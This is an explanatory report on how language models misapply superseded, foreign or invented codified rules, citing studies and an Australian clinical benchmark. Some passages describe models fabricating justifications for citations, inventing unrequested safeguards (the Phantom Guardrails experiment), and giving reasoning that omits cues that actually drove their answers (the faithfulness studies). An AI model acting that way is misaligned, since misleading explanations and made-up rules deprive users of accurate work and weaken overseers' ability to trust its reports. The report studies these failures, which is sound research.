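The principle that old law governs old events has exceptions. China replaced several statutes with a single Civil Code in 2021, and *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a newer provision may apply to earlier events if it fills a gap in the old law or protects people's rights better. Comparing two dates is therefore not always enough. The person answering also has to find the transitional rule, which is itself a codified answer and is often in a separate document.

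### Why models hold several versions

When a standards body replaces a rule, the textbooks, lecture notes, exam answers and web pages that repeat the old one mostly remain unchanged. Both versions end up in a model's training data, often without a date near the relevant sentence, so the model can learn both without learning when one replaced the other.

This also explains why a model's published cutoff date, when its training data ends, is a poor guide to which rules it knows. A rule that changed a month before the cutoff may appear in only a few documents, compared with thousands for the rule it replaced. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found that accuracy declined gradually as clinical guidelines became more recent, without a sharp drop at the cutoff. They also asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, whether old and new recommendations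 were correct in each year from 2000 to 2026. Its answers switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in fewer than 4% of cases.

Models sometimes apply the newer rule even when an older one governs. In tests on Chinese court cases, Huang and colleagues found that nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored above 70% when the new Civil Code governed and below 25% when an earlier statute did. Yet when shown a provision, the same models identified which of the two it came from at least 88% of the time, so they could distinguish the versions but applied the wrong one. The Code had been in force for years when developers trained these models, so the training data probably included a great deal of text about it. If so, the version a model applies depends more on how much training text there is about it than on whether it is new.

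Much the same applies to countries. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) found that seven of Google's Gemini models scored 11 points lower on average in cases that called for international guidance than in cases that called for American guidance. Some answers used British terms, such as the emergency number 999, but applied criteria more typical of the United States. A user in London could easily assume from the vocabulary that the rule was local.

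An out-of-date answer may also come with good evidence. According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan in 2025, after the drug lost its American approval for urothelial cancer. A model that still recommended it could cite genuine studies, and checking that those studies exist would not reveal that the advice was out of date.

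### AusClinBench

In *AusClinBench*, Daniel Epstein (2026), a general practitioner in Melbourne, tested how well 28 models know Australia's current clinical rules. Between July and October 2026, each model answered 142 questions twice, once from memory and once with the governing provision in the prompt. Each question describes a short scenario and has a single answer that a program can check. Epstein instructed the models to follow current Australian rules rather than practice in another country, and allowed them to decline. An answer counted as correct only if every part matched the answer key.

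In one question, a medical practice wants to quote three genuine, unpaid Google reviews on its website. The answer must state whether this is legal and give the maximum penalty for an individual. Australian law prohibits testimonials in advertising for health services, with a penalty of up to 60,000 Australian dollars. Someone reasoning from first principles might well allow honest reviews. Twelve of the 28 models got both parts right from memory, and all 28 did when given the provision.

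Accuracy from memory ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%. The table gives eight of the 28 models.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Correct from memory | Confident errors | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September | 92.7% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 86.1% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 83.9% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 79.6% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
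| Kimi K3 | September | 78.1% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | September | 76.6% | 19.0% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 54.7% | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | July | 51.5% | 47.8% | 0.7% |

With so few questions, the exact order near the top means little. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra Pro runs from 87.1% to 96.0%, and Epstein found no statistically significant difference between that model and Claude Fable 5.1. The three October models ran through a different service with some settings unrecorded, so their scores are harder to compare with the rest.

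A confident error is a wrong answer from a model that could have declined. The rate of these errors matters because a product can pass a declined question to a person, but nobody knows to check a confident error. Claude Haiku 5.5 was much less accurate than Grok 4.6, but its rate of confident errors was only about six points higher because it declined a fifth of the questions.

The models also did much better in some areas than in others:

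| Area | Questions | Correct from memory, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for subsidised medicines | 24 | 56.0% |
| Medicare billing | 52 | 64.8% |
| Duties to the medical regulator | 13 | 77.7% |
| Warning signs that need urgent care | 20 | 79.3% |
| Immunisation and screening | 28 | 87.6% |

The two lowest scores are for subsidies and billing, where a government could have chosen almost any rule. Warning signs of serious illness are similar everywhere, so a model can often take the answer from another country's medicine or work it out. This pattern fits the distinction between codified and derived answers, but the groups are small, and subsidy rules may simply change more often or appear less in training data. Epstein tested no doctors, so it is unclear whether 56% is worse than a typical doctor would score without looking anything up.

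### What supplying the provision changed

Epstein separates two kinds of mistake. A recall failure is a question that a model gets wrong from memory but right once it has the governing provision. An application failure, which Epstein calls a reasoning failure, is one it gets wrong both times. After removing questions unsuitable for this comparison and those a model declined to answer from memory, Epstein had 3,398 pairs of answers. In 791 pairs, the model made at least one mistake. Of these, 684 (86%) were recall failures, 81 were application failures, and 26 were cases where the model was right from memory but wrong with the provision.

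The last two figures are too small to interpret with much confidence. When Epstein ran one model twice under identical conditions, 2.8% of its answers changed, which is more than the 2.4% of all pairs that were application failures. Recall failures made up 20% of all pairs, far more than chance variation would produce.

Some apparent application failures in an earlier release came from the scoring. A model that answered "the entire limb" was marked wrong because the answer key had "entire_limb". Epstein gave eleven such questions a fixed list of answers. Nine of those changes were in a single revision that cut the number of application failures from 168 to 77, though part of the drop may be because choosing from a list is easier than producing an answer. At least one of the remaining failures looks real. On that question, 13 of the 28 models answered that no exception applied, even though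 the supplied provision allowed exceptions in "exceptional circumstances".

The share of recall failures is high partly because of the help the models received. They always received the exact provision from which Epstein had written the key, and on 37 questions it contained a required value word for word, so the model only had to copy it. Recall failures were 92% of the failed pairs on those questions and 81% on the others. The main result therefore still holds, but it describes cases where someone has already found the right text.

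Bergamaschi and colleagues tested what happens when a model receives the wrong edition, which Epstein did not. They used 630 cases based on recently updated American guidance. The seven Gemini models averaged about 71% with no guideline. Supplying the updated edition raised that average by 15 points, but supplying the superseded one lowered every model's score below what it had been with no guideline. A model that follows the text it receives will also follow an outdated text, so the benefit of supplying a provision depends on whether it is in force.

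### Superseded, foreign and non-existent rules

A model that answers wrongly from memory may have remembered an old rule, a foreign rule or no rule at all. To find out which, Epstein looked up the wrong answers that ten models had given from memory in July 2026, and could classify 153 of the 571. Of those 153, 66% gave a superseded Australian rule, 22% gave a rule from another country and 12% gave a value that no rule contained.

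These shares may not hold for the 418 answers that Epstein could not classify. It is easier to find an old guideline that contains a number than to show that no guideline ever did, so the true share of invented values could be well above 12%. Still, most of the errors that Epstein could trace were real rules from the wrong time or place. The prompt did not give the models a date, but it did tell them to use Australian rules, which makes the foreign answers striking.

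Population is another source of error, because many Australian rules differ for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Models did no worse overall on the 20 questions about these patients' care, but they had serious gaps on a few. When answering from memory, all 28 models got a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation wrong, and 25 of them gave the earlier Australian rule. Eight models answered a question about ear infections in children with an antibiotic dose from another country's guidance. When given the relevant provision, all 28 models answered the vaccine question correctly and 27 answered the ear infection question correctly. Four other questions asked for the rule for an Indigenous and a non-Indigenous patient side by side. Models got the Indigenous half wrong in 13 of 112 answers and the non-Indigenous half wrong in 6, a difference that could easily be due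 to chance.

Web search corrected many of these errors. In July, with search turned on and no provision supplied, all ten models improved, to between 84% and 95%. Epstein had written some questions so that the easiest answer to find online was an old or foreign rule. Search did not make the answers to these questions worse, although Epstein had expected it to. These results used an earlier version of the scoring, so they are not directly comparable with the table above.

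Every question in AusClinBench asks for the current rule, and search engines tend to favour current pages. The German questions that Prior and colleagues wrote about past events are harder to answer by search. With web search, the models they tested scored 20 to 24 points higher on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones. Good results on current rules are therefore weak evidence that a system with web search will find the rule that governed a contract signed in 2009.

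The Australian guideline gives no directive on five further questions about immunisation, so the correct response was to say so. In 115 of 140 answers, or 82%, the model gave a directive anyway. Epstein paired each of these questions with a settled one on the same topic, so that a model could not do well by declining everything. The models answered both questions correctly in only 23 of the 140 pairs. Five questions from one field cannot establish a general rate, but the models had an explicit option to decline and seldom used it.

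### A superseded rule in the answer key

Epstein made the same kind of mistake as the models. One question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive antibiotics after a single episode of acute rheumatic fever that did not affect the heart. Epstein took the original answer, ten years or until age 21, from a 2017 review article. In 2020 the Australian guideline changed to at least five years after the last episode or until age 21, whichever is longer. The benchmark marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current answer and gave eight credit for the 2017 answer.

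Epstein corrected the key on 23 October 2026, which raised or lowered every model's score by 0.7 points. The models had also received the 2017 text as the "governing provision", so Epstein had to discard their second answers to this question.

The automated check meant to keep the keys current did not catch this error. It downloaded each source again and confirmed that the quoted sentence was still there, which proves only that the quotation is accurate. A 2017 article does not change when a guideline replaces its advice, so the check would have had to look for a later edition of the guideline.

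Agreement among models also can't show whether an answer key is right. Most models were correct about rheumatic fever when the key was wrong, but on a billing question, eight of nine models agreed on an answer that contradicted the official source.

All the keys are one doctor's reading of the rules, and as of October the independent review that Epstein had planned had not taken place. A few wrong keys could matter for the highest-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra Pro. Epstein treats 95% as the minimum accuracy for a model that answers such questions, having raised the figure from 90% after seeing earlier results. The model's confidence interval includes both figures, so the test cannot show whether it passes. If the keys for two of the answers it got credit for were wrong, its whole interval would fall below 95%.

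## Citing a rule, explaining it and inventing a reason for it

AusClinBench marks only the answer, so a model can get full marks on a question and still be wrong about why the rule exists. People often ask for the reason next. A junior analyst who learns that a 4% quarterly return must appear in a GIPS report as 4% may well ask why the firm can't show an annual figure. A language model can usually produce a reason, but it may not be one that CFA Institute gave.

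### Five answers to one question

An analyst who asks "Why is this done?" may be asking why this firm reports 4%, which is because provision 2.A.12 requires it, or why the provision exists, which is because of whatever led CFA Institute to adopt it. This is Rawls's distinction between justifying an action within a practice and justifying the practice itself.

The table gives five answers to the analyst. All of them reach the right conclusion, that the firm must not annualise the return.

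| Type of answer | Example | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Governing provision | "Provision 2.A.12 prohibits it." | None |
| Provision with its documented rationale | "Provision 2.A.12 prohibits it, because CFA Institute regards an extrapolated return as simulated." | None |
| Right answer with an invented rationale | "GIPS prohibits it because short-term returns are volatile." | CFA Institute does not give this reason in its handbook |
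| Unsupportive citation | "Provision 2.A.10 prohibits it." | Provision 2.A.10 is about recording interest |
| Fabricated citation | "Provision 9.A.2 prohibits it." | The GIPS standards for firms have only eight sections |

When a professional standard settles a question, citing the relevant rule is a complete answer, even if it sounds like a refusal to explain. If the standards body has published its reason for the rule, it is useful to include that too.

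Some of these faults are much harder to catch than others. Anyone with a copy of the standards can see that there is no section 9. To see that provision 2.A.10 doesn't support the claim it is cited for, a reader has to open it and understand it. To catch the invented reason, the reader has to know where CFA Institute publishes its reasons and check that volatility isn't among them. Even then it is hard to be certain, because a standards body may have explained a rule in several documents over many years.

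An answer can also have more than one fault. A model might cite 2.A.12 correctly but then attribute the volatility argument to the GIPS handbook. A reader who looks up the provision and finds that the citation is correct will probably trust the rest of the answer.

A citation can fail to support a claim because it is out of date. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging a legal claim by whether the cited authority supports it for the relevant place, date and court. For example, the old IAS 1 paragraph on claiming compliance fails that test for a company that has switched to IFRS 18.

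### Where standards bodies publish their reasons

In the GIPS handbook, CFA Institute prints each provision in a box and discusses it underneath. Under 2.A.12, it argues that the performance of a fund, or of a group of similar portfolios, reflects only assets that the firm actually managed. Annualising a part-year return extends it to a full year, which "produces a simulated return and does not reflect the performance of actual assets". CFA Institute doesn't mention volatility there or exempt any type of fund.

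CFA Institute writes exceptions for cash when it wants them. For example, provision 2.A.10 lets firms record interest on cash when they receive it. The documented reason is that income on cash can be hard to accrue, because some short-term deposits have no published interest rate.

The handbook gives no reason for some provisions. CFA Institute illustrates the five-year requirement in 1.A.3 with four worked examples but never explains why it chose five. An honest answer to "Why five years?" is that the provision requires five years and the handbook doesn't explain the number.

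Accounting boards publish much of their reasoning. The IASB issues a basis for conclusions with its standards, including the views of board members who voted against them. The FASB explains its decisions in the updates that amend the Codification, but leaves those explanations out of the Codification. For example, its reasons for expensing research costs come from a 1974 statement, which stressed how uncertain the benefits of a research project are. A system that searches only the Codification can therefore find the rule but not the reason, and the model may then invent one.

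Medical guidelines often give reasons for individual recommendations. NICE publishes a short rationale for many of its recommendations, with a link to the evidence its committee reviewed. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology grade each recommendation by its strength and the quality of the evidence. If a model cites a trial to justify a treatment, a reader can check whether the guideline panel relied on that trial.

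The reasons for a statute are harder to establish. Legislatures produce committee reports and records of debates, known as legislative history, but hundreds of members may have voted for the same bill for different reasons. American judges disagree about how much weight to give this material. European Union regulations are easier to explain because the EU treaties require them to include the reasons for their adoption, which appear in numbered recitals before the first article.

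American court rules come with notes from the committee that drafted them. In its 2009 notes on counting days, the committee explained that the old method made deadlines needlessly complicated. A 10-day and a 14-day period that began on the same day usually ended on the same day, because the old method left out weekends only for the shorter one. When the rule-makers began counting weekends in short periods, they also lengthened many of those periods to offset the lost days. A model could easily miss this and guess that the committee wanted to speed up litigation.

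### The cash fund

Suppose the analyst asks a model why the firm can't annualise a quarterly return. The model correctly answers that GIPS prohibits it, and adds that short-term returns are too volatile to extrapolate. The second point is sensible, because a share fund that gains 4% in one quarter may well lose money in the next.

The analyst then asks about a cash fund that earned 1% last quarter on deposits whose interest rate hardly changes. If volatility were the reason for the rule, the rule would serve no purpose here. The model therefore tells the analyst that the firm may show an annual return of 4.06%. The firm puts that figure in its GIPS report and breaks provision 2.A.12.

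The documented rationale leads to the right answer. The fund's assets earned 1% in three months. They have not earned the other 3.06 percentage points in the annualized figure, however likely they are to do so. That figure is a forecast, even if a stable interest rate makes it a better one.

The volatility argument can also lead someone to apply the rule too strictly. If a share fund's value swung wildly over a 14-month record, someone who believed the argument might refuse to annualise the fund's return. Provision 2.A.12 doesn't prohibit annualising it, because the period is longer than a year.

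For an ordinary share fund with a three-month record, the invented reason and the actual rule lead to the same answer, so nobody notices the mistake. They lead to different answers in unusual cases, which people are especially likely to ask about because they already know what to do in ordinary ones.

An invented reason can also outlast the conversation. If the analyst writes in the manual that the firm does not annualise "volatile short-term returns", colleagues may follow the manual for years. An invented reason could waste the effort of people who want to change the rule, too. A firm that sent CFA Institute evidence of how stable cash funds are would be answering an argument that the institute did not make.

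Even a documented rationale does not fit its rule perfectly. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. The owner may have put it up because dogs disturb the customers, but the sign also excludes quiet dogs and does nothing about noisy children. The exact text of a rule matters because the rationale may not determine its details. GIPS provision 2.A.9, for example, requires firms to record a purchase or sale by its trade date. The documented rationale is to avoid a significant delay before the trade affects reported performance. CFA Institute accepts a delay of up to three business days, a limit nobody could have worked out from the rationale.

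A system can therefore use a documented rationale to explain a rule, and perhaps to interpret unclear wording, but not to create an exception.

### When a guess is useful

One objection is that reasons help people learn. An analyst who knows that CFA Institute objects to simulated returns is more likely to notice when Excel has produced them. Many rules also have no published reason, and a tutor who refused to speculate about any of them would frustrate students.

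The objection is right that reasons are valuable, but that doesn't justify presenting a guess as the real reason. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that when a model explains a person's choice, a fluent rationale can suggest a hypothesis or communicate a possible reason, but its plausibility doesn't show that it was the source of the decision. The same is true when a model explains a standards body's decision.

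A model can guess at the reason for a rule if it says that it is guessing. For example, it could reply: "The handbook gives no reason for choosing five years. My guess is that five years will often include both good and bad markets, but the rule applies even if they don't." The last clause keeps the guess from being used to justify an exception. The model also has to keep treating the reason as a guess in later answers, when the user asks about a more unusual case.

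Labelling a guess has limits, because someone may copy the guess into a training manual and leave out the words "my guess". And if a model attached the same warning to every explanation, readers couldn't tell CFA Institute's reasons from those the model guessed.

The wording of a question may affect whether a model invents something. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model read records of a board-game task. Every move was legal, but the instructions presupposed failures to fix. The model sometimes proposed a safeguard against repeated positions or occupied squares, which similar games have rules about but this one did not. When the instructions asked only for safeguards that the records warranted, the model did not invent this rule in any of 60 runs. "Why does this rule exist?" similarly presupposes a reason. "Has the standards body published a reason for this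 rule?" may be a safer question, although the experiment did not involve professional standards.

### How often models cite the wrong thing

Citations to real sources that don't support the claim now appear to be a larger problem than fabricated citations, at least among stronger models. Fabricated citations get the most attention, partly because courts have sanctioned lawyers for them. The best evidence on codified rules comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models without web access, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. For 350 of the questions, another model compared the answers with expert answers and classified the legal provisions they cited. Of 5,140 citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% gave the wrong provision and 1.6% gave a provision that does not exist. Checking only whether each provision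 existed would have caught about one in 29 of the bad citations.

The exact split is uncertain because a model that grades answers against one reference may mark a second valid provision as wrong. But the gap between 45.2% and 1.6% is too large for such errors to explain fully. Manrique and colleagues also found that the models whose answers seemed most relevant to the question tended to be less correct. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B scored highest of the 15 models for relevance but was in the bottom half for correctness.

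Weaker models may invent more. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) tested models including Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is tiny by current standards, and found that the most common failure was combining plausible parts of real regulations into a requirement or citation that does not exist.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) audited a much larger set of citations, though to academic papers. Ten small and mid-tier models without web search produced 69,557 citations on engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program searched three databases and scored each citation out of 100 for how closely its title, authors and year matched a real paper. With a pass mark of 80, the share that failed ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lowering the pass mark to 65 changed the range to 9.3% (GPT-5-mini) to 23.8% (Kimi K2.5).

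The lower figures are probably closer to the truth. Another model searched the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79 and classified 71 as genuine. Only 6% of the citations that scored below 80, or about 2.5% of all citations, resembled no known paper. Most of the others were distorted or incomplete references to real work. All ten models did worse when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones, much as models tend to be more accurate about old rules than new ones.

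The ten models fabricated no citations in 3,030 answers to a control prompt that told them not to cite anything. Naser also concluded from this that models fabricate citations only when someone asks for them, but the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction.

Researchers disagree about whether a citation that gives the wrong details for a real work counts as hallucinated. In *HALLMARK* (2026), Kim, Brendel and Reizinger tested programs that check citations and found that the choice of definition changed which program ranked first. A small citation error can matter more for a professional standard than for an academic paper. Readers can usually find a paper from a slightly wrong title, but writing "2.A.10" instead of "2.A.12" sends them to a different rule.

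Agreement between models is good evidence that a paper exists, but poor evidence that a legal answer is right. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave were real, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three gave. Invented titles vary at random, so models seldom invent the same one. In the Colombian test, however, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, which scored 90.5%.

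### Real sources that do not support the claim

Retrieval greatly reduces the risk of fabricated citations, because the system can link to documents it has found, but those documents may not support the answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than a sixth of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about a third.

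Researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, and it answered with a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had held. Both answers linked to real cases, so a lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would have found nothing wrong. An invented reason for a rule would count as a false statement under the study's definition, but only if the grader knew the real reason.

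These tools have since changed, so the rates should not be applied to current products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for this reason. The problem did not end in 2024, though. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, and getting a case that did not say what the answer claimed. This is one lawyer's experience, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) also cites evidence that the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall over eight generations of ChatGPT models.

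Models are not yet reliable at catching such errors, even when given the source. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, August 2026) took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them, either replacing the cited case with an unrelated one or keeping the case but changing the page number. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the text of the cited case or page supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

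In one example, a court cited a case about Donald Trump's casinos for the principle that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something close to the principle, although it doesn't. GPT-5 invented a similar justification for roughly two-thirds of the errors it missed. In most of these wrong-page examples, the court had quoted the case directly. When GPT-5 missed one of these errors, the quotation was absent from the page 92% of the time.

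Verma then told the models to check that the page itself supported the claim and that any quoted words appeared on it. The table shows the effect on four models for court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations rejected | Wrong pages caught with the instruction | Valid citations rejected with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
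| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

The instruction helped every model find more errors but also made each reject more valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6's error detection rose by 15 points and its false alarms by one point, a much better tradeoff than GPT-4o's. Some of the remaining misses may not be mistakes, because a case can make the same point on two pages. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. The test covered only case law, so it doesn't show how well models would check a citation to a short numbered provision, which should be easier to compare with a claim than a page of a judgment is.

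Models that can search for sources still raise false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, put errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and let models look up the citations. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was 55.0%. Together these figures imply that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false. It also took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

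Fluent writing also makes these errors harder for people to notice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers gave models the exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. None of the models wrote a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions. But they did very well on style and language, and at first the judgments seemed legally valid even to the examiners.

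### Whether a stated reason produced the answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. A faithful explanation can still differ from the standards body's reasons. For example, a model might reject the annual figure because it associates short periods with volatility, and report this accurately. Its explanation would be faithful, but if it attributed that reason to CFA Institute, the attributed rationale would be invented. Another model might recall that the answer was "no" and then recite the documented rationale, which would match CFA Institute's reasons without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

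Faithfulness matters because people use a model's stated reason to predict what it will do next. If the reason played no part in the answer, a user can't rely on it to predict how the model will handle the cash fund.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises two influential experiments on whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models often followed hidden cues to an answer but left the cues out of their explanations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the work to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in the written working 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current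 ones.

A professional can easily give such a hint by accident. An analyst who asks, "We don't annualise this because it's too volatile, right?" has suggested the reason. If the model repeats it, the answer may look like independent confirmation even though the reason came from the analyst.

A model trained to make correct statements may still give incorrect explanations. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), Ananthula and Kumarappan trained models to include short claims in their reasoning that a program could check. In a coding task, these claims matched the program's results 98.6% of the time, but the prose around them described unrelated algorithms. By analogy, a system could learn to cite provision 2.A.12 every time, because a program can check the citation, while its explanations remained unreliable.

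Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe how a model reaches a decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers rely on indirect tests based on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

No study appears to have directly measured how often models invent reasons for codified rules. The cash fund is a hypothetical example of how the harm could happen. Verma's results are the closest evidence, but the invented justifications in that study were about whether a page supported a claim. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a test that pairs correct answers with wrong explanations, but the researchers ask for the wrong explanations, so the test can't show how often models produce them unprompted. The rate for codified rules could be high, since standards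 bodies often publish their reasons separately from their rules, and other writers probably repeat the reasons less often than the rules. A model that cites the wrong provision almost half the time, as the Colombian results suggest some do, may be even less accurate about why the provision exists.

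## When the standard allows judgement, permits departure or is silent

A model should normally report the codified answer even when the standards body's published reason for the rule is weak and the model has found a better argument against it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument for this kind of deference, and testing his argument also helps to show where deference should end.

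### Raz's argument for deference

Raz built the argument on what he called exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, a friend offers Ann an investment that she must accept or refuse that evening. Ann is too tired to trust her judgement, so she refuses without deciding whether the investment is good. Raz thought binding rules exclude some considerations in a similar way. Moreso (2024) summarises the view in *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons*: a legal norm gives people a reason to do what it prescribes and an exclusionary reason not to act on the reasons against doing so.

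For professional standards, the argument has three premises:

1. The standards body should base a rule on reasons that already apply to the people who follow it. Fund managers, for example, already have a reason to give clients figures they can compare.
2. People act on those reasons more successfully by following the rule than by judging each case themselves.
3. They get this benefit only if the rule replaces their own judgement of the merits, instead of being one more consideration to weigh.

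If all three are true, a good argument against a rule is a reason to change it, but not to report a different answer while it is in force.

In accounting and investment reporting, the main reason to accept the second premise is that firms need to coordinate. Suppose 100 firms each choose the measure of return that they sincerely think best describes their funds. Every choice might be defensible, but clients couldn't compare the results. Even if one firm found a better method than the prescribed one, clients couldn't compare its figure with those of other firms.

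Raz defended the third premise by arguing that people who overrule an authority whenever they disagree with it lose the benefit of having one. Suppose a standards body gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, an accountant gets 80% right, and their mistakes are independent. The body alone is right on 18% of questions (0.9 × 0.2) and the accountant alone on 8% (0.1 × 0.8), so they disagree on 26%. An accountant who follows the body only when they agree is still right 80% of the time, while one who always follows it is right 90% of the time. To do better than 90%, the accountant would need a reliable way to identify the disagreements in which the body is wrong.

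### Mistaken, outdated and captured standards

Raz pointed out that a clear mistake is not the same as a large one. If someone adds up a column of whole numbers and gets a fraction, the total is clearly wrong, even if it is only slightly out. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone repeats the whole sum. A reader can correct a clear mistake, such as a misprint in a formula, without reopening the merits of the rule. Another rule lets American cities discount pensions at the return they expect on their investments. The economists who reject it may be right, and the error may be very large, but seeing it means working through the whole argument. A city treasurer who did that and then reported another figure would be reopening the rule.

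An outdated standard does more damage in medicine than in accounting. An outdated accounting rule still makes companies' accounts comparable if they all follow it. A clinical guideline deserves deference mainly because its panel knows the evidence better than most doctors do. If a large new trial shows that a recommended drug is harmful and the panel has not yet considered the trial, following the guideline may no longer be better for patients. A system should therefore mention important new evidence alongside a clinical recommendation, even if the panel has not updated the recommendation.

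A captured standards body serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. If large fund managers wrote a rule to make their own returns look better, the first premise would fail, because they would not have based the rule on their clients' need for comparable figures. But outsiders may struggle to tell a captured body from an honest one that made an unpopular choice. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, makes a related criticism of Raz's theory, which requires that people be able to know an authority is legitimate. Open consultations, published dissents and rules on who may sit on the board provide some evidence, though a model answering one question will rarely have examined that evidence.

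Even if Raz's argument failed for some standard, the text of the standard would be the same. A firm that claims GIPS compliance is telling clients that it follows the GIPS standards, so the claim is false if the firm calculates a return in some other way, however bad the rule is.

Stephen Darwall's objection to Raz helps to explain this. *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (Darwall 2011) argues that doing better by obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason for that person to have authority. A saver might do better by obeying a skilled financial adviser, but the adviser would not gain a right to obedience. Darwall agrees that real authorities create exclusionary reasons, but connects those reasons with accountability. This account fits professional standards well, because an accountant answers to a licensing board, and a GIPS firm answers to the clients who relied on its claim of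 compliance, even when the rule is not the best one available.

Other critics reject the idea of exclusionary reasons altogether. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* argues that ordinary reasons could do everything exclusionary reasons do in decisions about compliance, and Moore also criticises the concept in *Requiem for a Concept*. On one rival view, a rule gives people ordinary reasons strong enough to outweigh most arguments against it. In routine work the two views lead to the same answer, because comparability, a licence and a promise to clients easily outweigh one analyst's preference for another formula.

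Raz also accepted that a rule may exclude some considerations and not others. GIPS provision 2.A.12 excludes the argument that an annual figure would describe a good quarter better, but it does not exclude a legal duty to present returns differently, because another GIPS provision requires firms to obey the law.

### Two questions about the same rule

What a standard requires and whether it is right are different questions, and a system can answer both honestly. If a city treasurer asks what to report for the $1,000,000 pension payment due in 20 years, the answer is $258,419, which is the payment discounted at the expected return of 7%, as the accounting rule requires. If the treasurer then asks whether that is a fair measure of the debt, the system can explain the economists' objection and add that discounting at 4% would give $456,387. The treasurer could use the lower figure in the accounts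 and the higher one when deciding how much to pay into the plan.

A model that defended the accounting rule as good economics merely because it is binding would get the second question wrong. Someone who asks "How much do we owe?" could mean either question, so a careful answer would give the reported figure and say it is an accounting measure.

### Departures under IFRS

Many standards specify when professionals may depart from them. IFRS, for example, obliges a company to depart from a misleading requirement only if management concludes that complying would defeat the purpose of the accounts and neither the law nor the regulator prohibits the departure.

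The paragraph number of the main departure rule depends on the year. It is now paragraph 6E of IAS 8, because the IASB moved the departure rules there together with the rule on compliance claims. Companies still using IAS 1 follow paragraph 19 of that standard. According to the IASB's history of the rule, it was paragraph 17 in the 1997 version of IAS 1, and compliance only had to be "misleading" for the rule to apply.

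Paragraph 6J makes the exception very narrow. Management must consider how the company's circumstances differ from those of other companies that comply. If others in similar circumstances comply, the IASB presumes that complying is not misleading enough to justify a departure, although the company can try to rebut that presumption.

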